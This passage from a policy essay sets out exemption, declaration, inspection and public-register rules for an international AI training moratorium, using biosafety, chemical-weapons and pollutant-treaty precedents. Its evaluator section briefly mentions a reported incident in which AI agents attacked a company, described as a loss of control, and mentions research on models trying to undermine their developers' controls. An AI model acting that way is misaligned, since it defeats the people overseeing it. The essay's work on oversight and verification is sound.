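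The broad wording also affected work the pause was never meant to stop. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, told a federal advisory committee that her stop-work order covered surveillance of flu viruses already in circulation (KCUR (2014)). The November question sheet had to explain that surveillance should generally continue.

Ten of the 21 paused projects received exceptions, but this doesn't mean NIH refused the other 11, because some scientists never applied. Ron Fouchier, the Dutch virologist behind one of the bird flu experiments, did not apply and instead asked the government to define more precisely which experiments worried it. *Moratorium on risky experiments lifted for MERS mouse studies* (2017), a garbled repost of a news report, indicates that NIH had refused no requests by mid-December 2014. There seems to be no public count of later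 refusals, or of projects that NIH decided were outside the pause.

The pause was planned to last twelve months or less but lasted 38. By the end, Collins thought the 11 remaining projects were probably obsolete (Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*). Drafters of a temporary AI moratorium should therefore write exemption rules that would still be tolerable after three or four years. A hospital, for example, can't keep a team and a thousand chips idle for that long while its application is pending.

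### The project that needed no exception

The best-known decision of the period, which was not an exception, concerned an NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, to study bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reconstructs how NIH handled the grant. U.S. Right to Know is an advocacy group, and the article's experts are mostly critics of the research, but the article quotes extensively from emails the group obtained by suing NIH.

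In May 2016 EcoHealth reported that its Chinese partners had already combined parts of several SARS-like bat viruses. It proposed to test these hybrids on animal cells and on mice with some human genes, and to build similar hybrids from MERS. When NIH asked about the pause, EcoHealth replied that it did not apply to the first hybrids because they were only "SARS-like".

On 30 June the NIH official in charge of the grant sent this answer to more than a dozen colleagues. One replied that the SARS-like hybrids were "technically not covered by the pause", and others wrote that they had no concerns. A deputy director then asked whether any of the money was going to China. On 7 July, while she still had questions, NIH told EcoHealth that the work could proceed. EcoHealth had to stop and report if a hybrid showed a tenfold increase in growth.

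One hybrid later proved far more infectious in the mice than the original virus. In 2024 the government suspended the grant, partly because EcoHealth had not immediately stopped the experiment and reported the result, and it later barred the nonprofit and its former head, Peter Daszak, from federal funds. The viruses in these experiments were too different from the one that causes Covid-19 to have produced it. Daszak and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that paid for the work, told Congress that the experiments had never met the pause's definition of gain-of-function research, but critics dispute this.

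The procedure was poor, whoever is right about the definition. An exception would have required a written finding from the head of the agency, but staff who managed research of this kind ruled that EcoHealth didn't need one after a week and a few emails. If an applicant can get such a ruling that easily, it hardly matters how strict the exemption test is.

A cap in FLOP leaves less room for dispute than "reasonably anticipated", but a moratorium would also have vague terms, such as "medical technology". The sponsoring state might decide that the hospitals' model is an imaging model covered by the general authorisation, even though it also writes reports. The state should send that decision, with written reasons, to the board that reviews licence applications. The board should also have someone other than the hospitals run the checkpoint tests, because NIH's stopping rule depended on EcoHealth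 to measure and report the growth.

### The 2017 framework and its unnamed panel

NIH ended the pause on 19 December 2017, when its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), adopted a permanent review. The new rules applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning microbes that scientists had made more contagious or more deadly and that could probably spread widely and kill many people. A funding agency had to refer any proposal involving such microbes to an HHS panel, whose advice did not bind the agency (The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*). Collins called this "just a way of regularizing the process" that NIH had used for exceptions.

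The panel reviewed four projects, which ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, lists in *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*.

| Referred to the panel | Result |
|---|---|
| 2018 (two projects) | Approved with changes to raise benefits and reduce risks; money released in 2019 |
| 2019 | Dangerous part refused; NIH funded the rest |
| 2024 | Refused; NIH funded none of it |

The two projects from 2018 had passed scientific review in 2013 and then fallen under the pause, so their scientists waited more than four years. In the meantime, NIH let them spend the money on other research. The 2019 decision is a useful model for the hospitals, because a board could approve training on the scans but not on the doctors' reports.

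For the approved projects, ASPR records that no safer method would have answered the same question equally well. For the refused ones, it records only that the dangerous work was "not acceptable" as proposed. It doesn't name the 2024 project, since NIH keeps unfunded proposals confidential. A scientist planning a similar experiment therefore couldn't learn from these records why the panel refused.

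Two long-standing critics also objected to the test. Richard Ebright of Rutgers University pointed out that it required the risks to be "justified" in comparison with the benefits, but did not explicitly require the benefits to be greater. Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, said that some questions could be answered only by dangerous experiments, so the requirement that there be no safer alternative would not exclude those experiments.

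Lipsitch's objection applies to any necessity test, including the one the hospitals might face. The full training run is necessary if they ask whether the full-size model finds more tumours than a smaller one, but it may not be if they ask how to find more tumours, because a second radiologist might be enough. A review board should therefore decide for itself what question the applicant has to answer.

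Government auditors at GAO were more worried about the projects the panel never saw. They found in 2023 that HHS had set no standard for "reasonably anticipated," so agencies could interpret it differently. The panel may have received only four referrals because few scientists proposed such work, or because agencies sent few proposals on. The agency deciding whether to refer a project was also considering whether to fund it, and it had little reason to invite a review that could only delay or stop the project.

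GAO also asked HHS to publish information on who took part in the reviews, their expertise and how they applied the criteria. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), HHS had not acted on either recommendation by December 2025, nearly three years later. Another weakness was that the panel belonged to the same department as NIH, whereas GAO's criteria for good oversight call for a reviewer structurally separate from those it oversees.

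### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new policy on "dangerous gain-of-function research" and a suspension of federal funding for such research until the policy was ready. NIH suspended projects in June. The Chinese report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026) puts the number at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspension also stopped some work on antibodies. All 40 projects were still on hold in September 2026.

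The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, covers every disease-causing agent instead of three viruses. Federal agencies may not fund research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent easier to transmit or recreating an extinct one, if serious harm to society could result. The policy includes no waiver. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, explains that scientists' plans for reducing risk cannot get banned research authorised either.

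Research that only "could potentially" have one of these outcomes goes to a new review body, which has to confirm that it falls outside the ban. The review should take 90 days. An agency head can request a 30-day review if the work responds to a declared health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security, and if its benefits exceed its risks. The request only speeds up the review and does not lift the ban. But an agency head who makes one has already taken a position on the benefits and risks that the reviewers are supposed to assess.

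A footnote again contains an important provision, an instruction to weigh the benefits of medical research against the possible harm. Since serious harm is part of the definition of banned research, reviewers could decide that a project with large enough benefits is not banned. This would in effect exempt the project without the written finding that the 2014 clause required.

The new body addresses several of the complaints about the old panel. Its members' names will be public, they must have no conflicts of interest, and the body must report on its recommendations every year. The label "independent third-party" still overstates its independence, because the funding agencies set it up, officials can sit on it, and the agencies make the final decision.

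The new rules also depend heavily on scientists' own declarations. The body may audit at most 25% of declarations that a project is harmless, so a false one has at least a 75% chance of escaping audit. But an offender can lose current funding and be barred from receiving federal life-science money for up to five years.

Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks this policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University expects it to discourage all research on infectious disease. The virologist Wain-Hobson is more positive in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcoming case-by-case review of the grey areas because no list could anticipate everything biologists will try. He is right about lists, but the tuberculosis projects show how much harmless work can get caught while officials are still deciding what the policy's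 terms mean.

The review body was due by 18 October 2026 and the agencies' guidance by 17 November. The suspension continues until both are in place, so even if both deadlines were met, the scientists would have waited about 17 months before a review under the new rules was possible. A moratorium should not take effect until its review board can receive applications.

Neither the 2014 pause nor the 2026 ban covers purely computational work, except that the 2026 ban covers projects involving listed foreign countries or institutions. Federal money could therefore pay for training a model to design viruses, provided that nobody made the viruses. A training cap would cover that run if the run were large enough.

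### Where a treaty would differ

A funding pause, like NIH's rules on recombinant DNA, applies only to those who take government money, which leading AI developers don't need. In 2017 Lipsitch wanted to extend the pause to privately funded experiments. According to the 2026 policy, stopping all such research would require a new law.

When a funding agency makes an exception, it is also deciding how to spend its own country's money, and no other state has a formal say. Under a treaty, the other parties have given up something in return for the limit, so each exemption tests their trust in the state that benefits. A written finding in an agency's files might satisfy that agency's lawyers, but it would not reassure a rival state, especially if the exemption were granted on national security grounds.

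The 2014 test would also be a poor fit for the hospitals. Finding more tumours is a real gain for public health, but it is hard to call it "urgently necessary" in the way a vaccine is during an outbreak. NIH evidently read "urgently" broadly, since it excepted the MERS studies when the disease had sickened hundreds of people, nearly all of them far from the United States. The hospitals' sponsoring state could argue for a similar reading, but it would have to persuade governments that have no patients in the trial and no reason to read the word generously.

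## Declaring and reporting an approved training run

Even if the board approves the hospitals' run, neither the United States nor China vetoes it, and both inspectors sign, the other parties still need to know that the hospitals are training the model they described. NIH left that kind of checking to EcoHealth itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has much more detailed rules for a similar problem. It bans chemical weapons but lets states make small amounts of the same chemicals for research and medicine.

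### Permitted production under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The convention's Schedule 1 lists the most restricted chemicals, including sarin and other nerve agents. UK government guidance (2016) describes them as chemicals with a history as weapons and little or no use for anything the convention permits. One exception is nitrogen mustard, which doctors have used to treat cancer.

According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a state may make or keep these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Testing gas masks would be a protective purpose. The state may hold no more than one tonne in total at any time and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year. Within that ceiling, the rules depend on where the state makes the chemicals:

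| Place | Amount per year | Purposes | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" | Within the national tonne | All four | Yes |
| One further facility | Up to 10 kg | Protective | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Over 100 g, up to 10 kg each | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Yes |
| Laboratories | Under 100 g each | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | No |

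The state approves the sites in the first three rows. International inspectors check what happens there but have no say in whether the sites should exist.

The small-scale facility also has physical limits. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, the larger vessels together may hold no more than 500, and the production line can't be set up to run continuously. A state that wanted to cheat would therefore need time, and inspectors might notice. An AI exemption should similarly limit the number of chips in the cluster as well as the total FLOP. The hospitals' 1,024 H100s take more than 11 days to reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100s would reach it in under three hours, which leaves no time for tests during the run.

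The national ceiling is harder to copy, because ten medical models of 3 × 10^24 FLOP don't add up to one model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in the way that ten batches of nerve agent add up to one large stockpile. A ceiling on each state's exempt training would still force governments to choose among their own applicants. Under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP a year, for example, a state could sponsor three runs the size of the hospitals'.

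The laboratory allowance works because the amounts stay small even across many laboratories. Laboratories don't declare their production, so nobody outside the country can total it, but more than 10,000 of them would have to use the full allowance to make a tonne. Small training runs can add up to a large one if each continues training the same model, so an allowance for them should at least require developers to record which model each run continued.

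### Notice periods and annual declarations

A state planning a new facility must send the treaty's technical secretariat the facility's location, an equipment inventory and detailed diagrams at least 180 days before it opens. The state must also agree detailed inspection procedures before the facility starts work. It must give another 180 days' notice of planned changes.

After that, the state makes two declarations a year. At least 90 days before the year begins, it declares what the facility expects to make and why. Within 90 days of the year's end, it declares what the facility made, used and stored, and which ingredients went into what it made. Inspectors can compare the two declarations with each other and with what they find on site, where they may also install monitoring instruments. How often they inspect depends on the chemicals, the site and the work.

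At the smaller approved facilities, inspectors check that nobody is making an undeclared chemical, that the amounts fit the stated need, and that nobody is diverting the product. The same checks would suit an exempt training run, except that inspectors would look for secret runs instead of undeclared chemicals and copied weights instead of diverted chemicals.

The notice periods would not suit the hospitals, though, because they would have to wait 180 days to do 34 days of training. A long delay makes sense for a building that will stand for decades, so a moratorium could require long notice once, for the data centre, and short notice for each run. The technical body should already have a record of the hospitals' cluster, because MIRI's draft requires monitoring of anything above 16 H100s.

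### Late and incomplete declarations

States have not always declared on time. The first declarations on civilian chemical plants were due 30 days after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The United States, which had helped write the convention, submitted its declarations about three years late, in 2000, because Congress and the regulators were slow to pass the domestic rules. The verification annex's section on Schedule 1 chemicals sets no penalty for lateness.

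Incomplete declarations are a worse problem because they look like complete ones. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its chemical weapons, but inspectors later found traces of nerve agents it had not declared. In 2024, the organisation that runs the convention still did not accept the declaration as accurate and complete. Without samples and site visits, it would have had to rely on the Syrian government's account.

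A moratorium can handle late declarations fairly easily by requiring the declaration before training starts, so that a late one delays only the applicant. To detect false declarations, inspectors need access to evidence the applicant didn't write.

### What AI law already requires

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or the developer learning that it will. This duty has applied since August 2025. The hospitals' training run is less than a third of that size, so they would not have to notify the Commission.

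The Act does not make the developer wait for an answer before training. Its notice deadline would also be too late for a moratorium. If the hospitals had two weeks from the start of training to send a notice, they could send it nearly three days after passing the cap.

Since January 2026, California has required companies that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the companies must alert an authority within 24 hours. The largest companies also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

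California's definition of a critical safety incident includes the theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. Under a moratorium, other governments would want to hear about the theft long before anybody was hurt. The EU's voluntary code of practice is closer to what they would need, because companies that sign it promise a first report within five days of learning of a serious security breach, including stolen weights.

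### The hospitals' duties from first notice to final report

The hospitals' cluster trains at about 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP a week. The table is based on weekly reports and two week-long pauses for tests, so the whole run takes 48 days. The notice periods are suggestions, since no draft agreement sets any for exempt runs.

| Day | What falls due | Training so far (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before | Declaration of the run | 0 |
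| 1 day before | Notice of start | 0 |
| 7 | Weekly report | 6.2 × 10^23 |
| 11 | Training pauses; first test, days 12 to 18 | 9.7 × 10^23 |
| 14 | Weekly report, which should show no training since day 11 | 9.7 × 10^23 |
| 19 | Training resumes if the test is satisfactory, and passes the cap about seven hours later | 10^24 |
| 21 and 28 | Weekly reports | 1.24 × 10^24, then 1.86 × 10^24 |
| 29 | Training pauses; second test, days 30 to 36 | 1.95 × 10^24 |
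| 35 and 42 | Weekly reports | 1.95 × 10^24, then 2.48 × 10^24 |
| 48 | Training ends; last test begins | 3 × 10^24 |
| 78 | Final report | 3 × 10^24 |

Most of the declaration can repeat the application file. The useful addition is a cryptographic hash of the code and data, a short string that changes if anyone alters the files. The hospitals can share the hash without sharing patients' records, and an inspector on site can recompute it at any time. The notice of start has to come before training because the run passes MIRI's monitored threshold within three hours.

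The first test has to come before the twelfth day of training, while the model is still one that the moratorium would allow with ordinary approval. If the test goes badly, the hospitals stop and nobody holds a forbidden model. If the test came a day later, the worrying checkpoint would itself be above the cap, and someone might already have copied it. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation company Apollo Research, makes a similar point about commercial models, arguing that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

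The licence should schedule the test by FLOP count rather than by date. The day-11 figure assumes the chips work at 50% of their peak speed. At 60%, the run would reach the cap on day 10, before the planned test. A simple fix is for the training software to pause automatically at 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP until the inspectors arrive.

Engineers adjust a long training run all the time. If they had to ask permission for every adjustment, they would have the same complaint that biologists had about NIH in the 1970s. They should need approval before using new data, a technique outside the whitelist, more chips or a new site. They can include other changes in the weekly report.

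**Overruns.** The licence allows 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the software should stop training at that limit. A 1% margin for measurement error would allow about eight more hours of training. Training beyond that margin should trigger a halt, whether the cause is cheating or an accident. For example, if the cluster crashed and the engineers had to repeat three days' work, they would use about 9% more FLOP than planned. They could either include a reserve in the application or ask for a higher limit before they reach it.

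Inspectors also have to watch for training that never appears in the reports. A secret run of 10^22 FLOP would use only 1.6% of the cluster's weekly output. An electricity meter would probably not reveal it, so inspectors would need the records of which job ran on which chip.

**Incidents.** The hospitals should report any suspected copying of the weights, unexplained network connection or test result beyond the limit in a stopping rule to the technical body within 24 hours. They shouldn't decide which incidents are serious. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, claiming that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. That is an allegation, but a company and an outsider can clearly count incidents very differently.

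The final report should list the total FLOP, the data and the test results alongside what was declared, as well as every saved copy of the model. The 90 days that the chemical rules allow would be too long, because doctors could be using the model by then.

The hospitals are responsible for custody of the weights for as long as the model exists. If the model has 100 billion parameters, 34 daily copies of its weights would take up about seven terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. The hospitals should delete the copies they don't need while an inspector watches, though this wouldn't show whether somebody had already taken a copy.

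The chemical rules on transfers are a good starting point for rules on moving the weights abroad. Both states must tell the secretariat at least 30 days before a transfer, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third state. The one exception to the notice period is for up to five milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, transferred for medical diagnosis, where the states only have to give notice by the time of the transfer. Weights need stricter rules in one respect. The sender keeps a copy, so every transfer adds a place to guard.

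### Inspectors from the technical body or from rival states

Someone has to check these reports against what is happening in the data centre. In their draft, Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, but they hope tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will later make fewer visits necessary.

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, propose that the United States and China each send inspectors into the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question staff and read messages, code, work logs and records of computer use, but could not change anything. Companies already keep most of these records, so the plan needs no new technology. Choussat and Khoja see no need to wait for monitoring devices that protect trade secrets,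 which many people consider a prerequisite for a verified slowdown, because they argue that states can easily steal the secrets anyway.

They also think a forbidden run would be easy to spot, perhaps with AI agents searching the records. The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack suggests that analyzing the records is harder than getting them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, complained that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Permanent inspectors would have far more time, and counting FLOP is easier than working out why hundreds of agents attacked a company. But I expect them to be much better at catching a large undeclared run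 than at judging research.

The argument about secrets does not apply to the hospitals. Their doctors' reports describe patients, and no foreign government has a good reason to read them. Inspectors could check the hashes and look at samples with the names removed, and they do not need the hospitals' emails.

Resident inspectors would also be expensive. If 200 exempt runs a year each took 48 days, with one American and one Chinese inspector on site every working day, the two governments would need about 62 full-time inspectors in total. For a run this size, the technical body's staff would only need to be on site at the start, the tests and the end, and American and Chinese inspectors would be free to join them.

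### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Companies have started to let evaluators work inside their offices. On 12 September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By early December, Anthropic had come closer than OpenAI to keeping its promise.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR had begun work. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators get less access and independence. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one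 chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

Anthropic also pays one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against combining embedded evaluation with other significant business.

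OpenAI signed up four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, with protocols that include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The terms vary:

- METR will sample checkpoints and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. OpenAI concedes that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed.
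- Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the company's controls (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the plan).
- Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks from early December, unpaid. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it tells readers that its access is not "employee-like".
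- Goodfire will study the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objecting that nobody can read OpenAI's internal messages and that some evaluators may talk freely only to approved staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) is glad that credible partners are doing the work but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. I agree, mostly because Transluce's own description shows that the pledge isn't met for at least one of the four partners.

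Even Anthropic's version would not be enough for a moratorium. METR can't see the models' architecture, which an inspector would need to check the code against the whitelist and the FLOP against the model's size. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Every exempt model is internal during training, so a similar clause would keep other governments from seeing the results they need.

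Some of the terms are worth copying. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and Apollo may explain how redactions limit its conclusions. An exemption could also require training to stop if the hospitals refused an inspector something the licence covers, until they handed it over.

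## Public registers of exempted runs

Inspectors and embedded evaluators can examine an exempt run, but most governments and the public would know only what the technical body chose to tell them. A public register, a list of exemptions that anyone can read, would give outsiders something to check.

Publishing a register of exempted runs makes favouritism riskier for officials, because competitors can see who received an exemption. It also lets people the board never consulted check the entries. A researcher might notice that a group of hospitals had declared too few scans for the size of its training run, or that two applicants shared an address.

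A register also lets people compare decisions, as long as it includes refusals. They can compare decisions using UNEP's methyl bromide figures but not NIH's records on recombinant DNA.

A register that covers only one year can make a fair board look biased. Suppose a board decides 200 applications a year, ten from each of 20 states, and approves 60% of them. Even if the board is fair, any given state has about a 4.6% chance of getting nine or ten approvals and looking like a favourite, so in an average year roughly one of the 20 would look favoured by luck. A particular state would be that lucky three years running only about once in 10,000 times, so a register becomes more useful as it gets longer.

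### The Stockholm Convention's register

The Stockholm Convention, in force since 2004, bans or restricts persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that last for years and travel long distances. When the parties ban a chemical, they usually agree on a list of uses for which a state may claim a "specific exemption". The treaty requires a public register that lists these exemptions, the states that have claimed them and their expiry dates, according to the Convention's *Revised review process for entries in the Register of Specific Exemptions*.

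Actual entries usually contain more than that. The examples below come from the Stockholm Convention's *Register of Specific Exemptions* for Dechlorane Plus, a flame retardant, and from the Convention's page on polychlorinated naphthalenes, a group of industrial chemicals.

| State | Use | Amount per year | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Dechlorane Plus in heat insulators for defence | About 1 ton | No other material resists heat well enough |
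| Türkiye | Dechlorane Plus in aerospace, defence, medical imaging and spare parts | "Not known as yet" | No suitable alternative, and a change will take time |
| South Africa | Dechlorane Plus in spare parts | 58.31 grams in one case, numbers of vehicles in others | Several, from different companies |
| Russia (expired November 2025) | Naphthalenes for making other chemicals | 500 tonnes | "In accordance with Article 4" |

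Japan's entry shows that a government can publish the purpose, amount and justification of a military use, but Türkiye's was accepted with very little information. The secretariat checks that an authorised body sent the form, that the exemption is available and that the information is "unambiguous and complete" (the Stockholm Convention's *Specific Exemptions and Acceptable Purposes*). It does not judge whether the state needs the chemical, and it evidently accepts "not known" as complete.

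Register entries often omit amounts. In an April 2024 copy of the Stockholm Convention's register for decaBDE, another flame retardant, 11 parties had entries, but only Iran, South Korea and Viet Nam estimated how much they used. China, which had registered to produce and use the chemical, gave neither an amount nor a reason. Developers can state the FLOP of a training run in advance, so an AI register can require that figure in every entry. The simplest way to enforce this is for a licence to take effect only when the technical body publishes a complete entry.

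The Stockholm register also does not name the companies behind a state's claim. South Africa's entry, for example, combines applications from several unnamed firms. The register does not show how an exemption got onto the list either. In Down To Earth's *New proposal to add exemptions for a banned hazardous chemical*, a campaigner complains that governments added exemptions during the final negotiations, after a long review by experts. At the 2025 conference, delegates set out to narrow the exemptions for the pesticide chlorpyrifos, but the list grew to 14, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 29 April 2025* (2025). An AI register should therefore also list general authorisations and name whoever proposed each one.

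### Review and closure

Most Stockholm exemptions last five years. A state that wants an extension must send the secretariat a justification at least 12 months before the last conference before the exemption expires. A month later, the secretariat sends the justification to all parties and observers, who have about five months to submit information. The secretariat forwards this information to the parties, writes a report on matters such as alternatives, and circulates it three months before the conference decides.

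The Stockholm Convention's secretariat has kept to this timetable at least once. For the conference that opened on 28 April 2025, it circulated the states' justifications on 8 May 2024 and put them online. The parties also review exemptions for medical uses. In a decision under the Convention, they asked every state registered for a particular exemption that supports the production of medicines to justify it by 1 December 2025.

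Once no state is registered for an exemption, no state may register for it again. The parties have closed the exemptions for three chemicals under this rule, including the pesticide endosulfan. Russia's expired entry is still displayed, so after an exemption ends, readers can still find out who used it.

In June 2026 the Stockholm Convention's *Specific Exemptions* still listed exemptions for nine chemicals or groups of chemicals. By July nobody was registered for the naphthalenes exemption. But the list also grows, as in 2025, when the conference banned three more pollutants and attached exemptions to each (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025)).

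This review takes a year, which suits a chemical that factories will use for decades, but the hospitals would finish training long before any comments arrived. The technical body should publish each application when it receives it and take comments while the board is working. A 30-day notice period, like NIH's, would be long enough. Nobody answered NIH's notice about the Berkeley bacteria, so the technical body should also send applications directly to observers, as the Stockholm secretariat does with requests for more time.

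### Export licences and chemical declarations

American export control is close to the opposite of the Stockholm system. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, the Commerce Department must withhold applications, licences and decisions from the public unless the secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. According to a court ruling on Justia, the department refused under an earlier law to release even the names of licence holders. It had promised them confidentiality and argued that the names, combined with other information, could help their competitors.

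Congress and the GAO can see export license files, but a committee may not pass on what companies submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that keeping it secret is against the national interest. A 2025 amendment to the U.S. Code's *§ 4815. Licensing* also requires a report to two congressional committees listing the applicant, buyer, value and decision for each application. The report seems to cover only applications involving blacklisted buyers in countries under American arms embargoes.

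This secrecy lets officials choose which numbers to publish. The Bureau of Industry and Security left the number of applications out of its comparison with the Biden administration, and the public had no other way to learn it.

The chemical weapons regime lies in between. Under the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* of the OPCW, the organisation that runs the convention, every state routinely receives the others' annual declarations. The public gets only general information, unless the state concerned agrees to release more. This makes sense for nerve agents, because it lets the states that could act on a suspicious declaration read it while keeping it from terrorists.

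The weakness of the OPCW's rules is that a state can make information confidential simply by designating it so. The OPCW has a better test for deciding how closely to guard a document, based on how much damage disclosure could do and how much advantage it could give somebody (OPCW, 2008). An AI register could apply those two criteria to each field in advance, so that no state could hide an embarrassing fact by calling it sensitive.

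### Disclosure in the two MIRI texts

Neither version of MIRI's training article includes a public register. In the book version, *Article IV* forbids the agency to share information about a declared run unless it decides that the run breaks the treaty, in which case it must give all parties enough information to judge for themselves. This protects confidentiality well, but if the agency wrongly cleared a dangerous run, other governments would not have the information to notice.

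This rule may not cover exemptions, because the duty to report in the book version applies to runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and an exempt run is larger. The council would have to vote on the exemption, so its 15 members would presumably learn something about the run, but other states might learn nothing.

Scher and colleagues replaced this rule with one that has the technical body share information about declared runs with the United States and China, to support their own checks. Two governments looking for each other's mistakes are more likely to find them than an agency checking its own work. But the two countries with the largest AI industries would also learn about every other country's projects, while the states sponsoring those projects would learn nothing about American or Chinese ones. The draft does not specify how much information the technical body must share.

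To protect the underlying files, inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from the site, and staff access must be supervised and logged. The notes list health records, trade secrets, classified data and banking data as reasons for these limits.

### What publication could damage

Companies will worry most about trade secrets, and a moratorium's drafters have an additional reason to keep more efficient training methods secret. Publishing a method that halves the computing needed for a given ability has much the same effect as doubling everyone's cap. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the director can respond to such a method without publishing it, by lowering the thresholds immediately for 30 days when waiting would be a security risk.

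The location of a cluster is also sensitive because thieves or a government planning an attack could use it. Scher and colleagues cite START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, as a precedent for declaring sites. Under that treaty, the two sides exchanged the coordinates of their weapons in a classified agreement.

Even a count of three children with a rare cancer at a named hospital could identify them, so the hospitals should publish rounded totals for the whole consortium. Test transcripts could reveal more about patients, because a model may repeat parts of the reports it was trained on.

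Refusals are the hardest decisions to publish. If the board fully explained why a model trained on certain genomes would be dangerous, malicious readers would learn which genomes to use. ASPR avoided that danger by saying only "not acceptable", but honest applicants learned nothing from it. A standard list of grounds would be better, such as general text in the data, weak security, inconclusive tests or no need for so large a model. When the ground is dangerous biological data, the register could give only a yearly total. The technical body would also have to withhold public notice of these applications, or readers could identify the refused ones by their absence from the register. A total hides little in a year with one such refusal, but few of these applications should reach the board if the rules exclude most of them beforehand.

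### A register entry for the hospitals

In the table, "states" means all parties to the agreement, not just the United States and China. "Reviewers" means the board and the technical body's staff.

| Field | Who can read it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the consortium, sponsoring state, reviewers' declared interests | Public at once | Outsiders can look for conflicts of interest |
| Purpose, in a sentence | Public at once | Readers can compare similar applications |
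| Licensed FLOP, size of the model, number of scans | Public at once | Anyone can check whether the figures fit together |
| Decision, votes and standard grounds | Public at once | Approvals and refusals become comparable |
| Hash of the code and data | Public at once | Nobody can swap the files later without detection |
| Start date and progress | States at once, public after the final report | Thieves would like to know when checkpoints exist |
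| Test scores | States at once, public after the final report | Researchers can compare the forecast with the result |
| Security incidents | States at once, public after the repair or 90 days, whichever is sooner | An unrepaired weakness invites another attack |
| Address of the data centre | States only | Other governments can look for undeclared buildings nearby |
| Code and training methods | Reviewers only, on site | Others could use them to get more from the same FLOP |
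| Security plan and test transcripts | Reviewers only | They could help a thief or expose a patient |
| Scans and reports | Reviewers only, as samples without names | Patients have a right to privacy |

The hospitals should add a random string to the files before computing the hash, so that nobody can use the hash to confirm a guess about the contents.

Runs under a general authorisation need only a short entry listing the developer, class, FLOP and any earlier model the run continues. The Stockholm register leaves out states that use provisions open to every party. In an AI register, the same omission would hide developers who split one large project into several small ones.

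### Objections from both sides

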